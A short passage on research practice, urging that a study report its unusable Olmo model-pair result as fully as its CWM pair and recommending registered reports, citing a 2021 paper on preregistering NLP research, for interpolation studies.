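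The release should report the Olmo pair as prominently as the CWM pair, including its rates at every λ and why it couldn't be used to test the claim. One way to ensure that a null result is published is a registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before anyone collects the data. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) argues for this format in language research. It suits an interpolation study because reviewers could correct the endpoints and pass marks before the researcher runs any rollouts.
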